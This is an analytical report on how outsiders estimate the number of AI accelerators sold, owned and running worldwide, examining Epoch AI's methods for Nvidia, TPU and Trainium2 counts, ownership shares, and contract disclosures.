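The errors may not be independent, though. Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so its compute revenue includes payment for other parts. If Epoch has allowed too little for those parts, its prices per GPU are too low and its counts too high for every generation.

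This problem is hardest to avoid with Blackwell, because Nvidia's customers mostly buy it in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a rack at $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while HSBC puts it at $36,000. Part of that price counts as networking revenue, and other companies supply some of the components. Epoch AI estimated $35,000–40,000 of compute revenue per GPU, then extended the range to $33,000–42,000 in what it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

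Epoch also has to convert Nvidia's sales from fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. It assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter, so about a third of the 1.24 million GPUs above would count towards the first quarter of 2025. If Nvidia shipped more in January than in November, this assumption puts too many of them in 2024, but it doesn't affect the cumulative total.

### Nvidia's own count

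Jensen Huang's figures for sales through October 2025 exclude China, as do the Epoch estimates in this comparison.

| | Epoch's estimate | Huang's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The agreement between Epoch's estimate and Huang's count of 4 million Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to that count. Huang also said that those GPUs had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch attributes about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper, which would pay for 5 million GPUs at that price. Press reports also put the price of an H100 in the low to mid $20,000s by 2024.

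The Blackwell gap is more informative. Epoch may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving about $9 billion, the revenue from 300,000 Hoppers, to Blackwell would add roughly 230,000 Blackwells at Epoch's average price and close half the gap. Reducing that price by about 8% would close the rest, and Nvidia sells some Blackwell versions cheaper than those in Epoch's model.

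Rounding could also explain part of the gap. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, the actual count could have been between 5.5 million and 6.5 million dies, or 2.75–3.25 million packages. Epoch's estimate of 2.54 million packages falls below that range, but moving the $9 billion would bring it just inside.

#### Dies and packages

The table's 3 million Blackwells are half of the "6 million" that Huang stated, because Nvidia uses "GPU" to mean either a complete package or one of the two dies inside it. A rack of 72 Blackwell packages contains 144 dies, so 6 million would fill about 42,000 racks if Huang was counting dies, or 83,000 if he was counting packages.

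Nvidia's revenue was too low for 6 million Blackwell packages. It earned $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter to January 2025 and $111 billion from all its compute products in the next three quarters. Even if Blackwell had accounted for all of that, 6 million packages would have sold for an average of $20,300. Huang said in March 2024 that a B200, the first main Blackwell GPU, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Three million packages would have sold for an average of at most $40,700, which could still fall within Huang's range after subtracting Hopper and H20 sales in the same quarters.

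A Hopper package has one large die, so Huang's two figures add up to 10 million dies but only 7 million accelerators. Counting each die as an accelerator would overstate the number of accelerators by 43%.

### Google's TPUs

Estimates for Nvidia's competitors need more steps. AMD, for example, reports data-centre revenue but usually does not separate its accelerators from its server processors. It said that accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to assume that they made up 25–40% of AMD's $3.24 billion of data-centre revenue, so its highest estimate of accelerator revenue was 60% above its lowest, even before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

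No supplier separately reports its sales to Google, so Epoch estimates them from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was about $20 billion in fiscal year 2025. Executives said that custom accelerators made up 65% of AI chip revenue in the third quarter. Epoch applies that share to the whole year, which gives $13 billion, and attributes about 90% of that, or roughly $12 billion, to Google. Other analysts' estimates for Google range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

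The 2024 figure has a firmer basis, because Broadcom had only two main customers for custom accelerators that year, Google and Meta, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with the company. Subtracting that from Broadcom's $8–8.5 billion of accelerator revenue leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch also has to estimate what Google pays for each TPU. It adds up the costs of the logic die, the HBM, the packaging, and the remaining parts and testing. To estimate the price, it assumes Broadcom keeps about 60% of it as gross margin, with a range of 50–65%. A TPU that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin, $2,500 at 60% and $2,857 at 65%.

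Google buys several generations of TPU at once, at widely different prices. Epoch's median estimates are $4,100 for the v6e, $6,000 for the v5p (an older TPU built for training) and $12,000 for the v7 (the newest). The example below assumes that Google spent $12 billion in a year, with an invented split of half on the v6e, a quarter on the v5p and a quarter on the v7. At the median prices, Google would have bought 2.21 million TPUs. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

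| Assumption changed | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Google's spending is $13 billion or $11 billion | 2.03 million | 2.40 million |
| The v7's share of spending is 40% or 10%, with the v6e making up the difference | 1.92 million | 2.50 million |
| Broadcom's margin is 65% or 50% | 1.80 million | 2.57 million |

The margin matters most in this example. An error in the margin changes the estimated number of chips and their total computing power by the same percentage. An error in the mix of generations affects the computing power estimate less than the chip count, because an expensive TPU usually has more computing power than a cheap one.

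Public evidence on the margin of Broadcom's custom-chip business is limited. In 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the business could earn margins close to the company's overall level, then about 75%. In 2025 the company said these margins were lower, and UBS estimated 55%. Tan later rejected a suggestion of 45–50%, and Epoch infers 60–65% from his answer.

Other analysts' prices provide a partial check. One research firm's estimates for the v5e, v5p and v6e are close to Epoch's, but it put the v7 at $8,000, while another analyst estimated $13,000 and the technology publication The Information reported $12,000. A given amount of spending buys 50% more chips at $8,000 than at $12,000. These sources may also rely on the same contacts in the supply chain.

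Epoch's cost model draws on TSMC's packaging revenue and reports of its capacity, so an error about CoWoS capacity could distort the estimated price of a TPU. Epoch's information on the mix of TPU generations comes largely from conversations with experts, who said that Google tends to switch production from one TPU to its successor quickly. Misdating a switch by a quarter could therefore put a whole quarter's production in the wrong generation.

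### Amazon's Trainium2

In early January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators. On 5 February, Amazon announced "1.4 million chips landed", and Epoch adopted that figure.

Epoch had based its estimate mainly on Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. To estimate Amazon's total, Epoch also needed the share of Anthropic's Trainium2s at those sites and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s.

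Epoch has since published a version of the calculation that puts Amazon's total at 1.9 million Trainium2s, with a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million. It puts about 714,000 at the Indiana site and 320,000 at the Mississippi site, or 1.03 million in all. It assumes that these were 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. For the same count at the two sites, the highest shares give a total of 1.35 million and the lowest give 2.46 million, which is 1.8 times as many.

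Amazon's figure is compatible with the data-centre count. If the two sites had 1.03 million Trainium2s, about 370,000 more were elsewhere. Epoch's first estimate implied almost 1.5 million elsewhere, four times as many. Epoch therefore probably overestimated the number outside the two sites, although the site counts are uncertain too. Epoch describes Anthropic's share as a rough guess.

An older forecast would have come closer to Amazon's figure. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies another 275,000 from 2024 and a total of almost 1.4 million. The forecast was nearly a year old when Amazon gave its figure, so the match may be partly luck. But the forecast covered all Trainium2 production, so it did not depend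 on knowing Anthropic's share.

#### What "landed" means

Amazon did not define "landed", which could mean that the accelerators had been delivered or that they were running. Amazon said that Trainium2 was fully subscribed, which makes it somewhat more likely that "landed" meant running. On the earnings call, Amazon said the number was "over" 1.4 million, which probably means less than 1.5 million.

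The date the number refers to is also uncertain. Amazon published the number with its results for the quarter that ended on 31 December, but outside the financial section, so it is probably as of 5 February. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2s in the second half of 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 127,000 more by 5 February, so if "landed" meant delivered, the total at the end of the year would have been about 1.27 million.

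If "landed" meant running, the number delivered was higher. Suppose Amazon takes two months to install an accelerator after delivery. About 215,000 would then have been waiting to be installed on 5 February. That would bring the total delivered to about 1.6 million by that date, or about 1.5 million by the end of December. Epoch keeps 1.4 million as its best estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way.

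Estimates for Amazon's other accelerators are even less certain. Epoch estimates 2024 deliveries of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips at 200,000 to 1 million. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even 1 million of them would provide less than a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips. Epoch's estimates do not yet include Trainium3. Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to make about 180,000 of those chips in 2025.

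### Accelerators Nvidia has made but not sold

A sales estimate leaves out accelerators that are still in production or in a warehouse. Nvidia's inventory, which includes these, was $10.1 billion in January 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2025), a site that republishes company filings. Nvidia reported inventory of $21.4 billion in January 2026 and $31.6 billion on 26 July.

Nvidia held $6.65 billion of raw materials in April 2026, up from $2.53 billion a year earlier, according to OpenCapital's *Raw materials*. That was about a quarter of the $25.8 billion of inventory Nvidia (2026) reported for the same date. Epoch's method roughly assumes that all the raw materials are HBM. If they were, they would be enough for about 960,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each at an HBM price of $24 per gigabyte, or 1.54 million at $15.

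Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips in Nvidia's inventory from the value of its work in progress and finished goods. It first multiplies both values by the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from AI GPUs. It then divides the result for finished goods by the cost of a complete accelerator. It assumes that work in progress is half bare dies and half packages with memory, so it divides that result by the average of their two costs.

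The example below shows how much depends on that half. It assumes that work in progress totals $7 billion, that the bare dies for one accelerator cost $1,000, and that a package with its memory attached costs $6,000.

| Share still at the bare-die stage | Average cost | Accelerators in progress | With memory attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5,000 | 1.40 million | 1.12 million |
| 50% | $3,500 | 2.00 million | 1.00 million |
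| 80% | $2,000 | 3.50 million | 0.70 million |

The number of accelerators in progress varies by a factor of 2.5, and the number that have used memory and packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6. Epoch mainly uses the calculation to estimate how much of the world's packaging, memory and logic Nvidia has consumed, so the error is largest for logic. It applies the calculation to the change in inventory over a year. If inventory doesn't change over the year, Nvidia made about as many chips as it sold.

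#### Write-downs

When a company no longer expects to recover the cost of its inventory, it must reduce the inventory's value in its accounts. If Nvidia wrote 100,000 finished accelerators down from $6,000 each to nothing, its reported inventory would drop by $600 million even though it still held all of them. If it later sold them, revenue would rise but reported inventory would not fall.

Nvidia set aside $3.6 billion for inventory losses in the nine months to October 2025, up from $876 million a year earlier, according to Game Industry Library. Most of the increase was probably due to the H20. Nvidia's reported inventory rose by $9.7 billion over the same period. If all the provisions were for goods it already had, inventory rose by $13.3 billion before write-downs, and the reported change leaves out more than a quarter of that increase.

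Write-downs also show that growing inventory does not always lead to sales. AMD took a charge of about $800 million in 2025 on the MI308, its accelerator for China. Intel had hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators that year, but mid-year it disclosed $361 million of write-offs on Gaudi inventory. Until a company takes such a charge, outsiders can't easily distinguish unsold accelerators from stock built up for a large order.

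### The total in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that the companies it covers sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the cumulative total to about 20 million. The total includes Chinese accelerators from Huawei and Cambricon. The first version of Epoch AI's database, published on 8 January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

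Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s and a Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. Actual performance also depends on memory, networking and software, so two fleets with the same total in H100-equivalents can do different amounts of work.

Epoch gives 90% intervals for many individual estimates, typically a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but not for the total of 20 million. Applying the same factor to the total would give 13–30 million, which is probably too wide because errors for different companies partly cancel and the Nvidia estimate is more reliable than most. Suppose Nvidia accounts for 12 million with an error of 15%, Google for 4 million with an error of 50%, and everyone else for 4 million with an error of 50%. If the errors are independent, the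 total is between about 17 million and 23 million. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, it is between about 14 million and 26 million.

An error in the estimate for one product can be large without changing the world total much. Epoch's first Trainium2 estimate was too high by 1.1 million chips, or about 730,000 H100-equivalents. That was less than 5% of the world total Epoch published at the time, 15 million H100-equivalents, but it would greatly inflate an estimate of Amazon's computing power.

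Epoch's total also leaves out some chips, including some designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own accelerators, though most are probably much weaker than an H100. Epoch thinks all the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The total also includes accelerators that owners have retired, which makes it higher, but Epoch expects this to make little difference while sales are growing so fast.

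### Estimates for 2026

Fubon Research projects that Nvidia will supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026. Even if each were no more powerful than an H100, they would add at least two-fifths to Epoch's total. Nvidia's revenue and estimates of packaging capacity can show whether the projection is plausible, but they cannot confirm it.

If Nvidia meets its forecast for the final quarter, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion. Data centres accounted for 93% of revenue in the quarter that ended in October, according to Tom's Hardware, and compute has usually made up 80–85% of data-centre revenue. At those shares, compute revenue for the year would be $315–335 billion. Dividing that by Epoch's price range of $38,000–49,000 for the newer version of Blackwell gives 6.4–8.8 million GPUs.

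Fubon's figure is inside that range but near the top. The count could be lower if Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in the October quarter, costs more than Blackwell, or if networking has become a larger part of data-centre revenue. Fubon is almost certainly counting packages. If the 8.2 million were dies, the same calculation would give 4.1 million packages at about $80,000 each, far above any published estimate for Blackwell.

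Packaging capacity is a looser test. If TSMC's capacity grows steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 a year later, it can process about 1.09 million wafers in the months when it packages chips for sale in 2026. At a 95% yield, Nvidia would need about 540,000 wafers for 8.2 million packages of the Blackwell size assumed earlier, or 720,000 for the Rubin size. That is about half to two-thirds of TSMC's capacity, which is plausible for its largest customer. Fubon may have based its projection on similar packaging estimates, in which case the agreement adds little evidence for it.

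After 2026, prices will become a less reliable guide to how many GPUs Nvidia has sold. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has honoured prices it had already agreed despite paying more for components, but plans new prices for fiscal 2028. If it raises them by 10%, an analyst who still divides revenue by the old prices will count 10% too many GPUs.

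## Which companies own the accelerators, and how many are running

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. None of them publishes the size of its fleet, so outsiders divide each chip designer's estimated sales among the likely buyers. These estimates include accelerators that are still on their way to a data centre or waiting for power. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, probably 12–16 million were running.

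### What owners disclose

The hyperscalers' annual and quarterly reports give their capital spending and the value of their property and equipment. Meta's accounts have a line for servers and network assets, and Microsoft's have one for computer equipment and software, but both lines combine accelerators with ordinary servers. Epoch AI notes that the companies don't say how much of their capital spending goes to AI chips, or even to AI as a whole.

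Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Amazon spent the most, but a large minority of that went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 was released in March 2023.

A few companies have volunteered figures in calls, posts and presentations.

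| Company | Figure | Date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 340,000 Hopper GPUs, as a target | January 2024 | Whether Meta reached it |
| CoreWeave | 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts | End of 2024 | Types of GPU |
| Tesla | 120,000 H100-equivalents for training | September 2025 | How Tesla converted its chips |
| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2s | February 2026 | Amazon's Nvidia GPUs |

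CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is the only one of these companies to have published GPU counts over time. In its March 2025 prospectus, it reported 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, 53,000 at the end of 2023 and 250,000 at the end of 2024. In its quarterly results for 2025, it reported capacity only in megawatts.

### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

Nvidia describes its customers in groups. It attributed about 45% of its data-centre revenue to cloud service providers in the quarter to July 2024, and about 50% to "large" cloud providers in several later quarters. For the quarter to January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to hyperscalers, which its finance chief said meant the top five. Epoch AI assumes that the large cloud providers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that "hyperscalers" means those four plus Meta. The difference matters because if the four took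 50% and Meta took 13%, the five would have 63%.

Nvidia's own percentages are partly estimates. The company says in its annual report that it uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal data to estimate sales made through server makers and distributors.

To divide the total by company, Epoch starts with estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: GPUs bought in 2024 | Epoch: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch: same, 2025 |
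|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | No estimate | 125,000 | About 5% | 7–8% |

Omdia's total is far below Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's sales, so Epoch uses only Omdia's proportions. It scales them so that the five companies make up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a share it takes from Bloomberg's figures with an allowance for Oracle. The two sources are therefore independent evidence about the ranking but not the total.

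#### Capital spending as a check

Analysts have published little since early 2025 about each customer's share of Nvidia's sales, so Epoch uses capital spending to test whether the older estimates still hold. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion. If Meta's share was 11%, it would have spent $22 billion with Nvidia, or 31% of its capital spending. At 13%, it would have spent $26 billion, or 36%. Epoch prefers the higher estimate because the lower one implies that the percentage of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia fell in 2025, while Meta was spending more on AI.

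This is weak evidence, since Meta was also constructing buildings and either percentage is believable. Epoch also estimated Nvidia spending directly from each company's budget and got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, which favours the unadjusted figure for Meta.

The check is even weaker for Google and Amazon, which spend heavily on their own chips, but it is more useful for Oracle. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, which alone would suggest a 6% share. Epoch raises this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its data centres and says that the "vast majority" of its spending is on equipment. That implies just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch puts about 250,000 of them at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. That proportion is plausible for Oracle's largest project.

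Finally, Epoch adjusts for discounts, because hyperscalers reportedly pay 5–10% less than neoclouds. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 90% of the full price, the average price is 95% of the full price. Hyperscalers would then get about 6% more GPUs per dollar than the average price suggests.

### Nvidia's newer split

Nvidia now divides its data-centre revenue between two groups of customers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion and "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise" for $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. S&P Global (2026) gives $48.7 billion and $40.3 billion for the previous quarter. The second group includes neoclouds, government-backed projects and companies that run their own servers. In August, finance chief Colette Kress said this group would make up roughly half of the data-centre business (Estrada, *Nvidia CFO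 says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, 2026).

Both reports also give growth over the year before, which makes it possible to calculate the split for 2025.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale revenue | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.1 billion (calculated) | 59% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion (calculated) | 69% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | 55% |
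| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | 56% |

The July 2025 result is close to Epoch's 2025 shares, which add up to about 60%. The October 2025 result is much higher, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement one quarter later that hyperscalers accounted for "slightly over 50%" of data-centre revenue. Data-centre revenue rose 22% that quarter, to about $62.5 billion, and Nvidia said that hyperscaler revenue had increased too. If hyperscaler revenue was already $35.1 billion in October, it must have been more than 56% of the total in January.

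The newer category therefore probably covers more than the five companies Nvidia had in mind in January 2026. If so, those five account for less than 56% of recent sales, and an analyst who joins the two series will find some changes that come only from the different definitions.

### Did Meta buy 224,000 Hoppers or 340,000?

Meta's 2024 purchases are a rare case in which outsiders can compare an estimate for one hyperscaler with the company's own figure. Omdia's estimate of 224,000 is a third below Meta's target of 340,000, which Epoch AI treats as planned purchases for that year. Epoch calculates that the target equaled about 12.5% of all the Hoppers Nvidia sold in 2024.

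Much of the gap may come from reading the target as the number of H100s Meta would buy in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was describing how many the company would have by the end of that year, including those it already owned. Analysts thought at the time that Meta had bought about 150,000 in 2023. If so, it needed only another 190,000, and Omdia's estimate is 18% above that number rather than a third below the target.

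Another possible explanation is that Omdia counted only part of the year, which Epoch suspects because Omdia's total for Nvidia was so low. Meta may also have missed its target, or taken early Blackwell GPUs in place of some Hoppers. Meta never announced the outcome, so the comparison can't show whether Omdia was accurate.

### Estimated fleets at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

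| Owner | H100-equivalents | 90% interval or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 3.1–4.5 million for its TPUs alone |
| Microsoft | Roughly 2.7 million, Nvidia GPUs only | Calculated as 21% of 13 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | No interval published with the estimate |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 |
| xAI | About 550,000 | Capacity of two data centres |

Google's lead depends on the uncertain TPU estimate and on the conversion to H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI considers most accurate for training.

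Epoch's interval for CoreWeave looks too narrow, at about 3% either side of the midpoint. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of GPUs as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the mix was different.

Epoch AI warns that the ranges estimated for two companies can overlap even when it is clear which company has more. Suppose Nvidia has sold 10–15 million H100-equivalents, of which one company bought 20% and another 16%. Their ranges are 2–3 million and 1.6–2.4 million, but the first company has more whatever the total, because both estimates are shares of the same total.

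About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot list individually, mostly neoclouds. The estimate of this remainder depends on every other figure being right. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia GPUs twice, once under Oracle and once in the remainder, which had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. With the duplicates removed, a hyperscaler share of 67.5% would rise to 71%, so the double counting could explain why Epoch AI had earlier put the share at about two-thirds.

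"Owned" is also a loose term here. Epoch AI assigns accelerators to the company that controls them, and advises against using its figures to value anyone's assets. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of xAI's two large data centres in Memphis. At Abilene, Oracle is reportedly buying the computing equipment, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site.

### From delivered to running

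Epoch AI generally counts an accelerator as owned once the designer has recorded the sale, even if the accelerator is still at a server maker. It may not start running for months, and it may have no customer even after it is installed.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the number running by assuming a fixed delay between an accelerator's sale and its first use. With a delay of one quarter, 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and with two quarters, 12 million were. The delay has such a large effect because the world's stock tripled that year. If the stock had grown by only 20%, a one-quarter delay would have left less than 5% of it not yet running.

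CoreWeave has given the best public evidence on the installation delay. In May 2025 it said installation took about three months. By the end of the year, it said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwell GPUs "within weeks" of getting access to the necessary data centres.

#### Chips without power

Some companies have had accelerators they could not switch on. In a podcast interview in late 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his problem was now a lack of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than a shortage of chips. He did not say how many chips were sitting unused. The remark is good evidence because admitting to buying equipment it can't use is embarrassing for a company, though it also helps Microsoft explain to investors why it could not meet demand.

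Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025 and was operating 497,000 of them, which leaves about 23,000, or 4%, not yet running. Epoch gives 79,000 instead in its explanation, but that is roughly the number needed to fill all the capacity CoreWeave planned to add in the following quarter. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave had bought only about 40% of those by the end of December.

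Cost limits how long owners will leave chips idle. At $30,000–40,000 each, 100,000 unused GPUs tie up $3–4 billion while newer models reduce their value. But an owner that expects a shortage may still prefer to buy chips before it can use them.

#### Utilisation and retirement

Public evidence on how heavily installed accelerators are used is poor. To check its CoreWeave estimate, Epoch assumed that customers rented 80% of the available GPU hours at $2 an hour for Hoppers and $3 for Blackwells. This gave revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. Utilisation of 88% with prices 10% lower would give almost the same revenue, so the match does not confirm the 80%. Customers can also leave rented GPUs idle.

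Owners rarely announce when they retire accelerators. Epoch assumes CoreWeave retired half of its small 2022 fleet during 2023, but expects no retirements in 2026 because demand for older GPUs remains strong. If owners had scrapped a fifth of their accelerators during 2025, counting all past sales would overstate the year-end stock by only about 7%.

Depreciation lives, the periods over which a company spreads the cost of its equipment, are a poor substitute for retirement dates. From the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumed life to five and a half. These choices affect reported profits immediately, but neither company has to keep a server until its book value reaches zero or scrap it at that point.

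#### Owners and users

A company's fleet also differs from the computing power its AI researchers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, while Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI used a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is nearly two-fifths of the 16 million that were running if the delay was one quarter. DeepMind's figure is the least certain, at 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its fleet.

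### Estimates from satellite images and power

Analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity without the owner's help. Satellite images show when a building goes up and how much cooling equipment surrounds it. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an upper limit on how much hardware the site can run. Building permits give floor areas, and in the United States air-quality permits usually list the number and size of backup generators.

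Suppose an analyst counts 60 cooling units, estimates that each can remove 2–3 megawatts of heat, and assumes that a sixth of them are spares. The site could then support 100–150 megawatts of computing equipment. To convert that power into a number of accelerators, the analyst has to know which type the site uses. The table uses the power per accelerator in Epoch's documentation, which includes each accelerator's share of server and network power but not cooling power.

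| Accelerator | Power for each | Number in 100 megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 watts | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 watts | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,090 watts | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| TPU v7 | 1,700 watts | 59,000 | 135,000 |

The same building could hold 48,000 accelerators or 115,000, though the 115,000 would provide less total computing power. Accounting for uncertainty about cooling, the estimate ranges from 69,000 to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts can usually narrow this range because they know whose building it is and when it opened.

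Estimating chips from a disclosed power figure avoids the need to count cooling units, but the estimate is still imprecise. OpenAI said it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, or about a quarter either way. Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips. Epoch also assigns a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for chips.

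Satellite methods work best for large new sites built for one purpose. They miss accelerators in small or shared data centres, and new chips that replace old servers in an existing building. Where a cloud company runs ordinary servers and accelerators on one campus, the cooling equipment serves both. A finished building may also be half empty. Satellite methods are probably better than dividing up Nvidia's sales for xAI, which has most of its capacity at two well-known sites. But they mostly count only accelerators that are already running, so xAI's total in the ownership table is a little low compared with the others.

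### How many clusters are publicly known?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiled a database of about 500 large clusters from public information. Epoch AI now maintains the database and estimates that the June 2026 version covers 10–20% of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

A separate count, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), gives a similar result for Hoppers. It lists 460,904 in operation on 1 July 2026, about 11% of the 4.3 million that Epoch estimates Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Nearly half of the listed Hoppers are at one site, xAI's Colossus 1.

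Coverage is much worse for Blackwells. Air Street Press counts about 120,000 in operation, or 4% of the 3 million packages implied by Jensen Huang's figure for sales by October 2025. Its index also conflicts with Epoch's estimate that Abilene had about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. If all of that capacity came from GB200s, Abilene alone had around 200,000, more than the index counts worldwide. The index mentions Abilene only among its largest announced and unfinished projects, so Air Street Press seems to require firmer confirmation before counting a GPU as deployed.

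Known clusters are also an unrepresentative sample. National laboratories publish exact numbers, while the index relies on estimates for large private fleets. A catalogue can show how the biggest sites are growing, but multiplying its total by five or ten to estimate the world fleet would assume that unknown clusters have the same mix of chips as known ones.

### What developers disclose about training hardware

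AI developers could fill some of the gaps by disclosing the hardware they trained their models on, but many don't. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models with publicly downloadable weights. Using data from early May 2026, it found no sign of which chips were used to train more than 40% of them. Of the 3,876 models in the main count, 1,581 showed signs of Nvidia hardware.

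Their software searched each model's description page and any linked research paper or code repository for terms associated with particular chips. A strong signal, such as a reference to Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough on its own, and a language model judged the weaker ones. This method may overstate disclosure, because instructions for running a model on Nvidia GPUs can mention CUDA even if the developer trained it on other chips. It can also miss chips from companies the search did not cover, such as Cerebras.

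Training hardware is no better documented for closed models. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch's database lists it for only 38% of them, and some of that information did not come from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, but neither says which chips trained which model.

Mentions of chips in research papers are no better as a guide to fleets. Air Street Press projects that Nvidia will account for 91% of these mentions in 2026 and that mentions of TPUs will fall by 7%, even though Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company. Google uses its TPUs mostly for its own products and cloud customers, who have little reason to write papers about them. Even if a paper names the chip, an outsider trying to count a fleet would also need to know how many chips the developer used, for how long, and who owned them.

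## Computing capacity reserved under cloud contracts

AI developers often reserve computing power years before it exists. The contracts appear in the accounts of cloud companies, their customers, their landlords and their chip suppliers, nearly always as dollar amounts. At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, and Anthropic has disclosed deals worth roughly $800 billion. Several companies report the same cluster, so adding up their figures counts the same accelerators more than once.

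### How a reserved cluster appears in company accounts

Suppose an AI developer signs a five-year, $10 billion contract for a cluster that will open in 18 months. The cloud company adds $10 billion to its remaining performance obligations. A developer that publishes accounts also reports the $10 billion, as a lease that has not yet begun if the contract gives it control of particular machines, and otherwise as a purchase commitment. The cloud company also rents a building for $2 billion, which both it and the landlord disclose, and orders $5 billion of accelerators, which the chip designer counts as future sales. These five figures add up to $29 billion, although the developer will pay only $10 billion.

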